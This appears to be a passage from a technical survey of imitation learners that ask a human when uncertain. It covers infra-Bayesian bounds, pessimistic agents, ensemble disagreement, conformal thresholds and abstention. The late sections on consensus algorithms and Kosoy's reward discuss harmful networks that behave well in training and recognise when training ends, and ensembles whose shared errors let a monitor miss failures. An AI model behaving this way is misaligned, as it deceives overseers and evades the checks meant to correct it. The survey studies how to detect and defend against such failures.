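Under this definition, a hypothesis is true if, after every possible history, the real distribution of outcomes lies somewhere in its set. The distribution may change between steps, and an adversary who knows the history may pick it. Several hypotheses can be true at once. "She says yes on 2/3 of ordinary nights, and anything may happen when the guest comes" is true in Variant B, although it doesn't explain the allergy. The learner still needs realizability, meaning a true hypothesis in its class, but this requirement is much easier to meet.

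It can even be too easy. The hypothesis that anything may happen is always true, but it's useless because its worst case is as bad as possible. The theorems reflect this by defining regret relative to what a true hypothesis guarantees:

regret = T × max f(a) − expected total reward over T rounds.

A learner with low regret against every hypothesis in the class gets at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Appel and Kosoy chose this standard over regret against the best action in hindsight because, for some environments of this kind, that second type of regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

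Infra-Bayesianism also has a replacement for Bayes' rule. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes each element of a hypothesis as a scaled distribution plus a constant. After an observation, the learner keeps the part of the distribution that fits the observation and increases the constant by the expected value from the histories that the observation ruled out. Without this constant, a learner that assumes the worst might abandon a plan it had good reason to make. If a hypothesis contains a single distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

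### What the regret theorems promise

The first regret bound for such hypotheses came from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). In a bandit problem, the learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome. For a class of problems with a linear structure, Kosoy proved that regret over T rounds grows roughly like √T, so the average regret per round goes to zero. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to reinforcement learning in episodes and improved an earlier T^(2/3) rate to √T. They did not provide an efficient algorithm.

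*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an algorithm for a special case in which the average outcome of each arm obeys linear equations that the learner doesn't know. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid, a region that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes seen so far. It plays the arm whose worst outcome inside this region is best, and when the average of the observed outcomes falls far enough outside, it enlarges the region to include it. The learner therefore doesn't have to learn about outcomes that the adversary could choose but never does. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about log T of them can occur.

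Small changes make the problem intractable. For example, it becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball. The probabilities of three or more distinct choices form a simplex, so the problem may well be NP-hard when a demonstrator chooses among restaurants. Kosoy and Pathak also give a case where learning stays hard even if the learner can find the best arm for any known hypothesis without any computation.

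For safety, the more serious limitation is how these learners explore. The algorithm of Kosoy and Pathak assumes the worst about whatever its current estimate leaves open, but that estimate starts out narrow and therefore optimistic. The algorithm learns that an arm can turn out badly by playing it. A learner can make one fatal mistake and still have very low regret if it never repeats the mistake.

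### A test of the worst-case rule

Aryal and colleagues built the first infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other does so with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the first arm also occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to the world being risky and assumes the worst. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, and that probability may be wrong.

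| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The worst-case rule helps a great deal when the prior is badly wrong. It makes no difference when the prior is right and the world is probably risky, and in mostly safe worlds it makes the median regret about a hundred times as large. But all the agents had both kinds of world among their hypotheses, so the experiment shows what happens when the truth has too little weight, which is a milder problem than having no true model. Aryal and colleagues also note that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to time.

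### Set-valued hypotheses for an imitator

None of these results covers an imitator that queries the demonstrator. The learners all see a reward and never defer to anyone, whereas an imitator sees only what the demonstrator chose.

Some related work does learn from choices. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the class contains a correct description of which answers are acceptable, but not of how the demonstrator chooses among them. It shows that picking the most likely model can fail in this setting, and gives another method that does nearly as well as the demonstrator. If both answers are acceptable on ordinary nights, the mismatch in Variant A disappears, because it no longer matters whether the agent says yes 60% or 67% of the time. The allergy in Variant B still matters, so the class has to take the guest into account.

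In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), the learner predicts a set of answers. A prediction is correct if it contains the answer that appears and nothing that the true hypothesis forbids. With finitely many hypotheses, the best learner makes fewer mistakes than there are hypotheses. For infinite classes, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays bounded, grows roughly like √N or grows in proportion to N. In *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), the learner must instead give a single answer and errs only if the true hypothesis forbids it. The learners in these three papers can't abstain, and each guarantee holds only if the class contains a true hypothesis.

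A querying version of the imitator would keep several credal sets and take each action with the lowest probability that any distribution in any of them gives it. If one surviving set always contains the demonstrator's distribution, the imitator acting alone is never more likely to take an action than she is, for the same reason as with the margins. With the hypothesis that leaves guest nights open, it would make no dangerous recommendations in Variant B and would query on 1% of nights once the other hypotheses had been ruled out.

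The difficulty is the number of such hypotheses. Suppose the request lists 100 details, each present on 1% of nights, and for each detail there is a hypothesis that allows any answer on nights with that detail. The imitator then queries on 63% of nights. No answer can refute a hypothesis on nights when it allows any answer, so these queries continue until the designers add a rule for retiring hypotheses. They could retire one after 50 answers on nights with its detail look like answers on any other night. But such a rule again treats agreement in the record as evidence of safety, and the designers have to decide how much agreement is enough.

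A network could also learn which inputs call for less precise predictions. In *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) trained classifiers whose outputs define credal sets, with wider sets indicating greater ignorance, and reports that they recognise unfamiliar inputs better than standard methods do. But such classifiers may not recognise a request as unfamiliar when it only mentions one extra guest.

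### The pessimistic agent

The minimum rule originated in an agent that pursues rewards. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an agent that considers its most plausible models of the world and chooses the policy whose worst case across those models is best. A mentor can act in its place. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent does at least as well as the mentor in the long run. They also prove that designers can make the probability as high as they like that the agent never causes an unprecedented event, for events up to a chosen level of complexity. Nobody has to define which events are bad. The agent is tractable only for very simple model classes, and its guarantees assume that one of its models is true.

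Part of the argument seems to hold without that assumption. Take an event that has never happened, such as recommending unfamiliar specialties when the guest with the allergy is present. For any leading model, a rich class also contains a variant that makes the same predictions until the event occurs and then predicts no further reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed, as with Cohen's twins, and a pessimistic enough agent takes the variant into account. This holds even if the leading model is wrong. The agent only has to recognise that an action would count as the event, which is easy when the event is the agent's own choice and the request mentions the guest. If the event is a consequence such as an allergic reaction, a wrong model may fail to predict it.

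This protection also has a drawback. The first recommendation in a new city or for a new client is unprecedented too, so the mentor would have to set a precedent for each before the agent would act.

### A pessimistic imitator as a restraint

Developers often train a program to earn rewards while limiting its KL divergence from a trusted imitator. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this can fail when the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian one. After any simple event that has never happened before, a nearly reward-maximising policy can have a small divergence from the imitator, with a bound that doesn't depend on the amount of training data. They also trained a language model to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive replies from a student. Even with its total divergence limited to 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) per conversation,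 the model learned mostly to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student received a neutral score. Another language model preferred the original teacher's conversations 89% of the time.

A pessimistic imitator avoids this failure if the true demonstrator is in its top set. In that case, the imitator's probabilities never exceed the demonstrator's, so any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. The same argument works with a margin wide enough to cover the demonstrator.

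In Variant B the assumption fails, so the restraint fails too. Once only the 2/3 model is left, each yes on a guest night uses ln 1.5, or 0.41 nats, of the reward-seeking program's budget. A budget of 20 nats would allow 49 dangerous recommendations, although the divergence from the agent herself would be infinite after the first. In Variant A the margin of 0.07 causes the opposite problem. The imitator's probabilities sum to 0.86, so a program that always acts uses at least 0.15 nats per decision and exhausts the same budget within about 130 decisions. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the program decline to act, ideally by asking a human demonstrator.

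Cohen and colleagues tested only the ordinary kind of restraint, because nobody yet knows how to approximate the pessimistic imitator well for large models. An ensemble of networks might stand in for the top set. They call this a possible step in the right direction, but where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse it without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant part of the posterior.

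## Robot imitators that query when an ensemble disagrees

Years before Cohen and colleagues suggested an ensemble as a substitute for the top set, roboticists were using ensembles to decide when an expert should take over. An *ensemble* is a group of neural networks that learn the same task from the same recordings. Each network starts from different random weights, so each learns a slightly different policy. If their outputs are close together, the imitator takes the average as its action. Otherwise, it hands control to the demonstrator.

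*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds this idea to DAgger, the standard interactive method. In each round of DAgger, a decision rule picks whether the demonstrator or the imitator acts at each step. The demonstrator also supplies the action she would have taken at every step, and the imitator then retrains on all the data so far. Letting the imitator act is useful because it reaches situations that the demonstrator would have avoided, but some of those situations are dangerous.

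Under EnsembleDAgger's decision rule, the imitator acts only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ.

Here ā and σ² are the mean and variance of the networks' actions, and a* is the demonstrator's action. Menda and colleagues call the first condition the discrepancy rule and the second the doubt rule. An earlier method, SafeDAgger, used only discrepancy. Menda and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on discrepancy is too strict far from danger and too loose close to it. They add the doubt rule because a careful demonstrator rarely goes near dangerous situations, so the networks have few examples of them and should disagree there.

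Using both conditions requires the demonstrator's action at every step, either to carry out or to compare with the imitator's. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which uses EnsembleDAgger as its baseline, describes that method the same way. This requirement is acceptable during training, but an imitator meant to save her time afterwards can use only the doubt rule, which never compares the networks' actions with hers.

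### The pendulum and the running robot

In the first test, a motor had to balance a simulated pendulum upright. The demonstrator was a mathematical control law, and the imitator was an ensemble of ten networks. Menda and colleagues set the two rules so that each let the imitator act in the same share of all possible situations. The doubt rule let it act near situations in the training data. The discrepancy rule let it act in more scattered situations, because the trained ensemble's action also happened to match the demonstrator's in some situations far from the data, and these were often dangerous.

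They also ran each rule with fixed thresholds for six rounds and repeated this 30 times. A failure meant the pendulum reached a state from which the demonstrator could not recover. The doubt rule had no failures, while the discrepancy rule had some at both thresholds they tried. The stricter threshold reduced failures, but the imitator learned less. With only 30 trajectories per round, the doubt rule's true failure rate could still be as high as almost 10% in any one round, or about 1.7% if the rate is the same in all six.

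The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 18 measurements and six control signals. The ensemble had five networks, fewer than in the first test, to save computing time. Training lasted seven rounds, and the researchers repeated it 100 times for each setting. For any given loss in the shared system's score, the doubt rule produced a better imitator than the discrepancy rule. Adding the discrepancy rule to the doubt rule always improved the shared system's score, but it improved the imitator at only one setting, and only slightly.

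These results support querying on doubt when unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones. Menda and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks have bottlenecks, where even an expert must often pass close to danger. The networks have plenty of examples of these bottlenecks and so agree, even though small errors matter most there. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), from a robotics laboratory at Berkeley, treats novelty and risk as separate reasons for a handover and accounts for an intervention budget. Neither of the two EnsembleDAgger tests left out an input that the demonstrator relied on, so they don't show how well the doubt rule works when such an input is missing.

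### When the demonstrator needs time to take over

The demonstrators in these tests were programs that could answer instantly, which people can't do. Demski raised this problem in his 2021 argument with Cohen. A self-driving car might ask for help just when it has to swerve. A person who would have swerved safely if she had been driving might crash if the request comes while she is sipping a drink.

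Cohen's first reply was that querying makes no difference in such a case, because the problem lies in the behavior being copied. The imitator learns from what the demonstrator does when it calls on her. If she crashes when she has to take over at the last moment, an accurate imitator will learn to crash too, whether or not it queries her.

His remedy is to warn the demonstrator a few steps ahead. She starts driving in a simulator that shows the car's surroundings, so she has her bearings by the time the car defers to her, and the recorded action is that of an attentive driver. A small team could cover many cars this way, though there would be false alarms because the imitator has to predict its own future disagreement. Demski doubted that the procedure was tight enough to stop a harmful model from exploiting it. For ordinary robot errors, the more immediate limit is that nobody gets a warning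 if the networks agree.

### What the spread measures

The spread among the networks is often described as an approximation to Bayesian uncertainty. Menda and colleagues checked this by fitting a wavy curve to eight points with two ensembles of ten networks each and a single network with *dropout*, which switches off random units on each run so that repeated runs give different answers. Their *DropoutDAgger* (2017) had used dropout to measure confidence. They compared the results with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method of curve fitting whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. The ensembles looked most like the Gaussian process, and the simpler ensemble needed the least training. But the researchers had rescaled each method's uncertainty to have the same total, so they compared only where the networks were uncertain. The threshold χ also depends on how large the uncertainty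 is, and they offered no method for choosing it.

The travel agency example shows where the spread can come from. Suppose each network has an input that is 1 when the guest with the allergy comes and 0 otherwise, and he has not come yet. Training adjusts each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on this input stays at its random starting value. On his first visit, these untrained weights affect the outputs.

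In the simplest kind of network, the log-odds of a yes on guest nights are b + w, where b has settled at ln 2 and w is the untrained weight. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the highest and lowest of five networks typically differ by about 48 percentage points on the guest's first visit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they differ by about 5 points. A program that queries when the difference reaches ten points would query only in the first case, although neither ensemble has been trained on a night with the guest. Weight decay, a common way to reduce overfitting, pulls unused weights towards zero and removes even the larger difference if training lasts long enough.

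If the networks don't have this input, they can't distinguish a guest night from any other night. Their spread is then the same on both, so no threshold can separate the two.

The networks can also all be wrong in the same way because their kind of output doesn't suit the task. Suppose a driver avoids a post by steering 10 degrees to the left or to the right, equally often. A network that minimises squared error will learn the average, which is straight ahead. More data and more networks only make the agreement closer. Menda and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the demonstrator mostly has one preferred action. The discrepancy rule would catch the error, since the average is always 10 degrees from what the driver does. A policy that outputs a probability distribution could represent both routes, as a diffusion policy does by turning random noise into an action in small steps. But then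 the spread among actions drawn from one network reflects the driver's variability, so the trigger has to compare the distributions of different networks.

Using more networks makes the estimate of the spread more reliable. If their outputs are normally distributed, five networks have about a 13% chance of showing less than a quarter of the true variance, and ten networks about a 2% chance. But even a perfect estimate would measure only how much training runs differ from one another. It would also indicate how far the demonstrator is likely to be from the networks if she were like one more training run. Her action would then lie outside the range of five networks a third of the time, and outside the range of 100 networks about 2% of the time, by the symmetry argument that Goel and colleagues used for their validators. A person is not another training run, so there is no such limit on how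 often her action falls outside the range.

### Independent and common errors

Suppose five networks answer a yes/no question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are wrong together once in 100,000 cases. Now suppose that a shared problem, such as a missing input, makes all five wrong in 5% of cases, and that their errors in the remaining cases are independent. If each network's overall error rate is still 10%, all five are wrong together in at least 5% of cases, which is at least 5,000 times as often.

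The table shows what happens to an imitator that queries whenever any two networks disagree.

| Networks | Queries, independent errors | Unqueried errors, independent errors | Queries, common cause | Unqueried errors, common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 18% | 1% | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% | 22.5% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 88% | practically none | 63% | 5.0% |

With five networks, the ensemble with a common cause queries about half as often as the other. Someone comparing the two by each network's accuracy and the number of queries would choose that ensemble, even though it makes nearly all the unqueried errors. Increasing its size from five networks to twenty almost triples its queries but prevents almost no further errors.

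A designer can't tell the two cases apart from the disagreements alone, because disagreements may become less frequent simply because the networks have improved. The answers that DAgger collects during training would help. The designer could use them to count how often all the networks were wrong about a situation before training on it, provided the demonstrator had also labelled the situations where the networks agreed.

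### Whether larger networks disagree less

When Cohen announced his imitator in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, several commenters asked whether an ensemble could stand in for its set of top models. Vladimir Mikulik worried that the top models might all have correlated errors, either because they were coordinating or because the method used to approximate the posterior produced similar models. Cohen agreed that this could happen with neural networks and said he claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

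Vanessa Kosoy was more hopeful, suggesting that ordinary training from different random starting points might give something like the top N models. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that there was strong evidence that models trained by the same basic process behave in highly correlated ways. He connected this with the finding that very large networks tend to have low variance, and expected the variance to keep falling as networks grow. He was commenting in a discussion, not reporting a new experiment, but the variance between trained models is the right quantity to consider.

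For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given situation,

average squared error = (average prediction − her action)² + variance among networks.

The first term is the squared *bias*, the error that the networks have in common. The doubt rule measures only the second term. Suppose the demonstrator turns the wheel by 20 degrees, and small networks turn it by 14 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Their average squared error is 36 + 16 = 52. Larger networks with the same average but a standard deviation of 1 have an error of 36 + 1 = 37. The larger networks are more accurate, but a rule that hands over to the demonstrator when the standard deviation reaches 2 degrees would do so only with the small networks. It would let the larger ones turn the wheel 6 degrees too little on average.

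Larger networks often also have less bias, in which case a smaller spread is justified. But making a network larger doesn't reduce the bias caused by a missing input, so Hubinger's trend would make the doubt rule less and less sensitive to that kind of error.

### The price of many networks

In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski uses the name "consensus algorithm" for any method that acts only when a set of models agrees. A Bayesian might use the 100 most probable models. Someone working with neural networks might train 100 of them with different starting weights and settings.

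Cohen thought that keeping 100 models need not take more computation than finding the best one. A Bayesian who wants the most probable model has to compare it with the others anyway, and the consensus algorithm just keeps the runners-up. He argued that most of the work of learning goes into this search, and that both methods can take the same shortcuts.

Demski replied that deep learning has already taken the most important shortcut, which is to hold one model at a time and improve it step by step. It therefore has no runner-up models to keep, so an ensemble of N networks takes N times as much computation to train and run. Menda and colleagues report the same proportional increase. The added computation was small for five or ten little networks but would be a serious obstacle for the largest models. Designers could reduce it by letting the networks share their early layers, but then every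 network would miss whatever those layers fail to pick up.

One could also save copies of a single network at different points in its training. Demski objected that the copies would be similar to one another, that the older ones would be worse and cause useless disagreements, and that a harmful structure in the final network would probably have had precursors from the start. For the last point he cited research on "lottery tickets", small parts of a randomly initialised network that happen to be well suited to the task.

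In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano objected to the amount of computation the consensus algorithm needs. He expected efficient algorithms to run one model most of the time, but the consensus algorithm has to run every model that might outweigh the correct one. This multiplies the computation for each decision by roughly the ratio of the harmful models' total weight to the correct model's. Christiano gave a significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which no computer could handle. Kosoy thought that an efficient algorithm could consider several plausible models without running all of them. She argued that a harmful model must do something similar, since it has to keep track of both its own plans and the world it is predicting. Christiano answered that this doesn't show how to write such an algorithm, and that a harmful model may have a much shorter list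 to consider.

### Whether repeated training is enough

For neural networks, Demski suggested replacing the assumption about the top 100 models with one about how often training goes wrong. The table gives the chance that every network in an ensemble is harmful if training runs go wrong independently.

| Share of training runs that give a harmful network | 5 networks | 100 networks |
|---|---|---|
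| 50% | 3% | practically none |
| 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

He feared that the share of harmful networks might be very high, because a large enough network probably contains harmful lottery tickets whatever its starting weights, and the same training process may favour them each time. At a share of 99.9%, it would take about 4,600 networks to reduce the chance that all of them are harmful to 1%. If the outcomes aren't independent, even that many may not help. At least one harmless network must also be about as accurate as the others, or the designers will be tempted to discard it. Demski thought that to imitate a person, one of the networks would have to learn her behaviour almost exactly, which might again take many attempts.

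Cohen didn't recommend training a huge number of networks and doubted that it would help much. He argued that if step-by-step search can lead to general intelligence at all, it must search regions where very different models lie close together, since a capable learner has to come up with diverse hypotheses. Demski took this to mean that a large network may already contain an ensemble, and asked how anyone would check whether its parts agreed.

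Hubinger also doubted that step-by-step search could supply a varied sample. It finds whichever good model is easiest to reach, and he thought getting it to return many models drawn independently from all the good ones would be very difficult. Cohen found it hard to imagine a human-level scientist that worked this way, because even understanding an ambiguous remark means considering more than one interpretation. Hubinger answered that a simple search process can still produce an intelligent system, as evolution did. The two claims are compatible, because a trained network may be able to consider many explanations even if the training process that produced it tried very few networks, and the doubt rule compares only the networks.

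Cohen acknowledged that he had no way to extract diverse models from a network. He considered this a clear and perhaps tractable research problem, and said ten hours of failed attempts would be far too few to give up on it. Demski replied that people he knew had spent much longer on the consensus algorithm and concluded that it led nowhere. He agreed, though, that a theoretical proposal shouldn't have to wait for a version that works with neural networks. He had also called the slowdown the least of the method's problems.

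### Forcing the networks to differ

In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy listed several ways to get more varied models. Designers could add noise during training or evolve a population of networks. Both produce more varied networks than different starting weights alone, but designers still need enough compute for the whole population.

Another of her suggestions is to train, for each prediction, a second model that has to give the opposite answer, and to compare how long the two take to train or how large their weights become. If the opposite answer is nearly as easy to learn, the data don't settle the question and the imitator should ask. Wiener and El-Yaniv's classifier used a similar test, with the rise in training error as its measure. This method searches directly for a plausible rival instead of relying on one to turn up by chance. But it needs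 a new training run for every prediction, which would mean about 49,000 runs in the travel agency simulation, with about 12,300 recommendations and four questions for each. The test also fails when the networks have no information about the guest, because the opposite answer is then as hard to learn on his nights as on any other.

Designers could also reward the networks for disagreeing on requests that the agent hasn't answered, while still requiring them to fit her recorded answers. The networks would then disagree about the effect of any input that the record leaves open, including a guest who has never come before. But most such inputs are harmless, so the imitator could query on most nights, as it did with the 100 hypotheses that each left some nights open.

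Kosoy's most ambitious suggestion doesn't need an ensemble when the imitator is in use. It trains a single network on a large number of artificial worlds, where the designers know the true probabilities, and teaches it when to make a prediction and when to ask. Asking earns 0, and a prediction earns

1 − (1 − δ) × max [(pᵢ + ε)/(qᵢ + ε)], with the maximum taken over the outcomes i.

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome i, qᵢ is the true probability, and δ and ε are small constants that the designers choose. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, an exact prediction scores 0.1. Predicting yes with probability 2/3 when the true probability is zero scores about −60, which cancels the reward from about 600 exact predictions. In Variant B, if the network can't detect the guest, saying yes 2/3 of the time on every night would score an average of −0.5 per night, so the network would do better to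 ask every night. If it can tell when the guest has come but not what he can eat, it does best to ask only on the nights he comes.

This reward penalises errors that an ensemble would share, because it compares the prediction with the truth instead of with other predictions. Kosoy said the formula was probably not quite right but something similar might work. Hubinger objected that a network trained on such a reward might not keep behaving as intended, because a harmful network could behave well during training and use information about the real world to recognise when training was over.

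Kosoy answered that the network would have no contact with the real world during training, and that if the real world is like a random draw from the artificial ones, the network can't tell the difference. She accepted that this is again a realizability assumption, and Hubinger seriously doubted that it would hold in practice. The assumption now concerns the range of artificial worlds instead of the list of models of the demonstrator. In the travel agency example, the network would learn to ask about undetectable guests only if the artificial worlds contained enough of them and it could recognise from the agent's records that it was in such a world. It couldn't do this from the records alone, because the agent's answers in Variant B look just like those of an agent who says yes at random 66% of the time.

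## Query thresholds set from observed errors, and random checks

Kosoy's reward compares predictions with true probabilities, which designers know only in artificial worlds. In real use, the best available check is to compare predictions with what the demonstrator does when she answers a query. Several methods set the query threshold from the imitator's recorded errors in predicting her answers, and their guarantees hold even if no model in the class is right.

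Most of them use *conformal prediction*. Suppose an imitator steers a car, and the designers have 99 situations that it wasn't trained on, each with the demonstrator's steering angle. They score each situation by how many degrees the imitator's angle is from hers, and take the 90th smallest score, say 4 degrees. In the next situation, the *prediction set* contains every angle within 4 degrees of the imitator's. If the new situation is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that all orders of the 100 were equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank among them. The set therefore contains the demonstrator's angle with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however the imitator chooses its angle, but a worse imitator gets wider sets. The imitator queries when the set is too wide.

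Exchangeability rarely holds for an imitator, because its actions affect which situations come next. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) therefore calls its coverage guarantee an idealised reference. It measures a situation's novelty by its distance from the situations the expert has already labelled. In simulated robot tasks, its learner matched or exceeded the expert's reward with up to 96% fewer queries than DAgger. But novelty is a weak sign that a guest has an allergy. If a request lists 100 details, each present on 1% of nights, two ordinary requests typically differ in two of them, and the allergy adds only one more difference.

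### Updating the threshold after every answer

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, do without exchangeability. Their method, ConformalDAgger, changes the threshold q whenever it observes the demonstrator's action:

new q = old q + (γ/p)(err − α).

Here err is 1 if her action fell outside the prediction set and 0 if it fell inside, α is the desired miss rate, γ is a step size, and p is the probability of observing her action at that step. With α = 10%, a miss raises q nine times as much as a hit lowers it, so q stops drifting only when about one action in ten falls outside the set.

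Dividing by p makes up for missing answers. If answers arrive with probability 0.2, each one counts five times, so on average q moves as it would with an answer at every step. The robot asks for an answer when the set is too wide, and the human also steps in at random with a small probability. Without these random interventions, p would be zero whenever the set was narrow, and q could never grow again.

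With a constant step size, their guarantee is

|average miss rate over T steps − α| ≤ (B/γ + 1/p)/T,

where B is the largest possible score and p is now the smallest probability of an answer at any step. The bound requires no assumption about how the situations arise. Zhao and colleagues state it for every run, but it can hold only on average over which answers arrive. If none happens to arrive in the first thousand steps, q doesn't move and the set could miss every time. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) accordingly describes the result as long-term expected coverage.

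The guarantee also takes longer to become useful when answers are rare. With γ = 0.6B, the bound comes within one percentage point after about 670 steps if p is 0.2, but only after about 10,200 steps if p is 0.01. Rare answers also make q jump. At p = 0.01 and α = 10%, one observed miss raises q by 54B. The robot then queries at every step, and each hit lowers q by only 0.06B, so it takes about 900 answers to undo the jump. This is a lot of work for the demonstrator, but it is consistent, because one observed miss stands for a hundred, and a hundred misses need 900 hits to bring the rate down to 10%.

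The method also assumes that the human's decision to step in doesn't depend on whether the robot is wrong. In the robot-arm experiment described earlier, people withheld necessary corrections from robots that failed often, which would make such a robot look better than it is.

### What happened when the expert changed her mind

Zhao and colleagues tested ConformalDAgger on a simulated robot that carries a cup to a place the expert chose. After several rounds of use and retraining, the expert switched to a different place. The share of steps with an intervention rose from about 20% to about 60% with ConformalDAgger, but stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger, whose three networks had all learned the old goal. At the switch, the expert's actions fell outside ConformalDAgger's intervals at most 40% of the time, while the rate for EnsembleDAgger, with intervals of three standard deviations, reached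 100%. The extra interventions let the robot learn the new goal sooner.

The two methods performed about equally well when the expert stayed the same or only the robot's starting position changed. LazyDAgger, which hands control to the expert when a classifier predicts that the robot's action will differ greatly from the expert's, also reacted to the switch but needed more interventions than ConformalDAgger.

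In a second test, a real robot arm wiped a marker line off a whiteboard. It had learned from 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, and then the human switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested many more interventions after the switch and learned a clearer zigzag than EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger. The interface also queried the human at random with a probability of 20% to get a steady supply of answers, so the conformal method relied on random checks as well as its own trigger.

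The designers still have to choose how wide a set can be before the imitator asks for help. In the simulation, a limit of 0.03 made both ConformalDAgger and EnsembleDAgger ask on 70–80% of steps even before the expert changed. At 0.09, EnsembleDAgger failed to detect the change. ConformalDAgger worked with limits up to 0.15, but at 0.18 or above it sometimes failed to request help and relied on the random interventions.

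Intervals can have good average coverage and still miss many times in a row. Zhao and colleagues also tested the update on Amazon's share price, with the true price visible 10% of the time. With one forecasting model, the intervals contained 90.2% of the prices, but the longest run of misses averaged about 29 steps. If misses had been independent, even a run of ten would have been very unlikely.

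### What the average leaves out

ConformalDAgger's interval extends a distance q to each side of the robot's action, with a separate q for each side. Its width depends on recent errors, not on the current situation. This suits a change in the expert's behaviour, which affects many steps in a row, but not Variant B, where a guest with an allergy comes on 1% of nights, because his presence doesn't widen the interval that night.

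In a yes/no example, the deterministic travel agent recommends unfamiliar specialties every night except when the guest comes, and the imitator's only model predicts "yes" every night. A prediction set containing only "yes" is right on 99% of nights, so it meets a target of 90%, 95% or 99%, although it is wrong on every guest night. With a target of 99.5%, the update alternates between this narrow set and one containing both answers, until the imitator uses the narrow set half the time. Because the set's width doesn't depend on whether the guest comes, the imitator queries on half of all nights to prevent half of the dangerous recommendations.

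The original agent in Variant B is also random on ordinary nights, which makes the fault harder to see. She says yes on 66% of nights, compared with 66.7% for the surviving model, and this gap reaches two standard errors only after about 20,000 fair answers. In Variant A, where the mismatch is harmless, she says yes on 60% of all nights, and the gap reaches two standard errors after about 200 answers. Checking the overall rate therefore takes about a hundred times as many answers to detect the dangerous fault as the harmless one.

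In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) count failed tasks instead of mismatched actions. They train a small network to predict how far a robot's action will be from the expert's, and the robot asks for help when the prediction is above a threshold. To choose the threshold, they run the robot on a set of test tasks with each of K candidates and count the failures. They certify a candidate if a robot failing at the highest acceptable rate would have a probability of at most δ/K of failing that few tasks. With probability at least 1 − δ, every certified threshold keeps the failure rate on future tasks acceptable, provided those tasks come from the same distribution as the test tasks. Among the certified thresholds, they pick the one with the fewest requests for help. Average success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher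 than with the same kind of robot policy acting alone.

For example, with ten candidate thresholds, 100 tasks, δ = 5% and an acceptable failure rate of 10%, a threshold passes if it leads to at most two failures. A robot that fails whenever the guest comes, and only then, passes 92% of the time. It should pass, because its average failure rate is 1%. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% for a single threshold would take about 3,000 tasks without a failure. The imitator in Variant B would not pass, but it would recommend the dangerous food about 20 times during the test, so the designers would need to run the test in a simulator.

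### Putting a price on asking

Instead of limiting the rate of errors, designers can give each query a cost and try to keep the total cost low. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning with Abstentions*, study a learner with K rules, each of which specifies when to predict, what to predict and when to abstain. A mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs c, which is typically less than 1. Over T rounds, their algorithm's expected regret relative to the best rule is at most

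√(2(c² + 1) T ln K).

The bound holds for any sequence of inputs and labels, so none of the rules has to be exactly right. A KWIK learner, by contrast, must avoid every inaccurate prediction, which it can do only if one of its hypotheses is true.

Low regret still allows many mistakes. Suppose the learner has three rules for the deterministic agent: always predict yes, always abstain, or abstain when the guest comes and predict yes otherwise. With c = 0.2, the third rule is best, but its loss per decision is only 0.008 lower than that of always predicting yes. The bound allows the learner to be wrong on every guest night for about 36,000 decisions, which include about 360 visits. Without the third rule, always predicting yes is best unless the penalty for asking is less than 1% of the penalty for a dangerous recommendation. In that case, always abstaining is best, and a learner with low regret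 tends to ask, even though no rule takes the guest into account.

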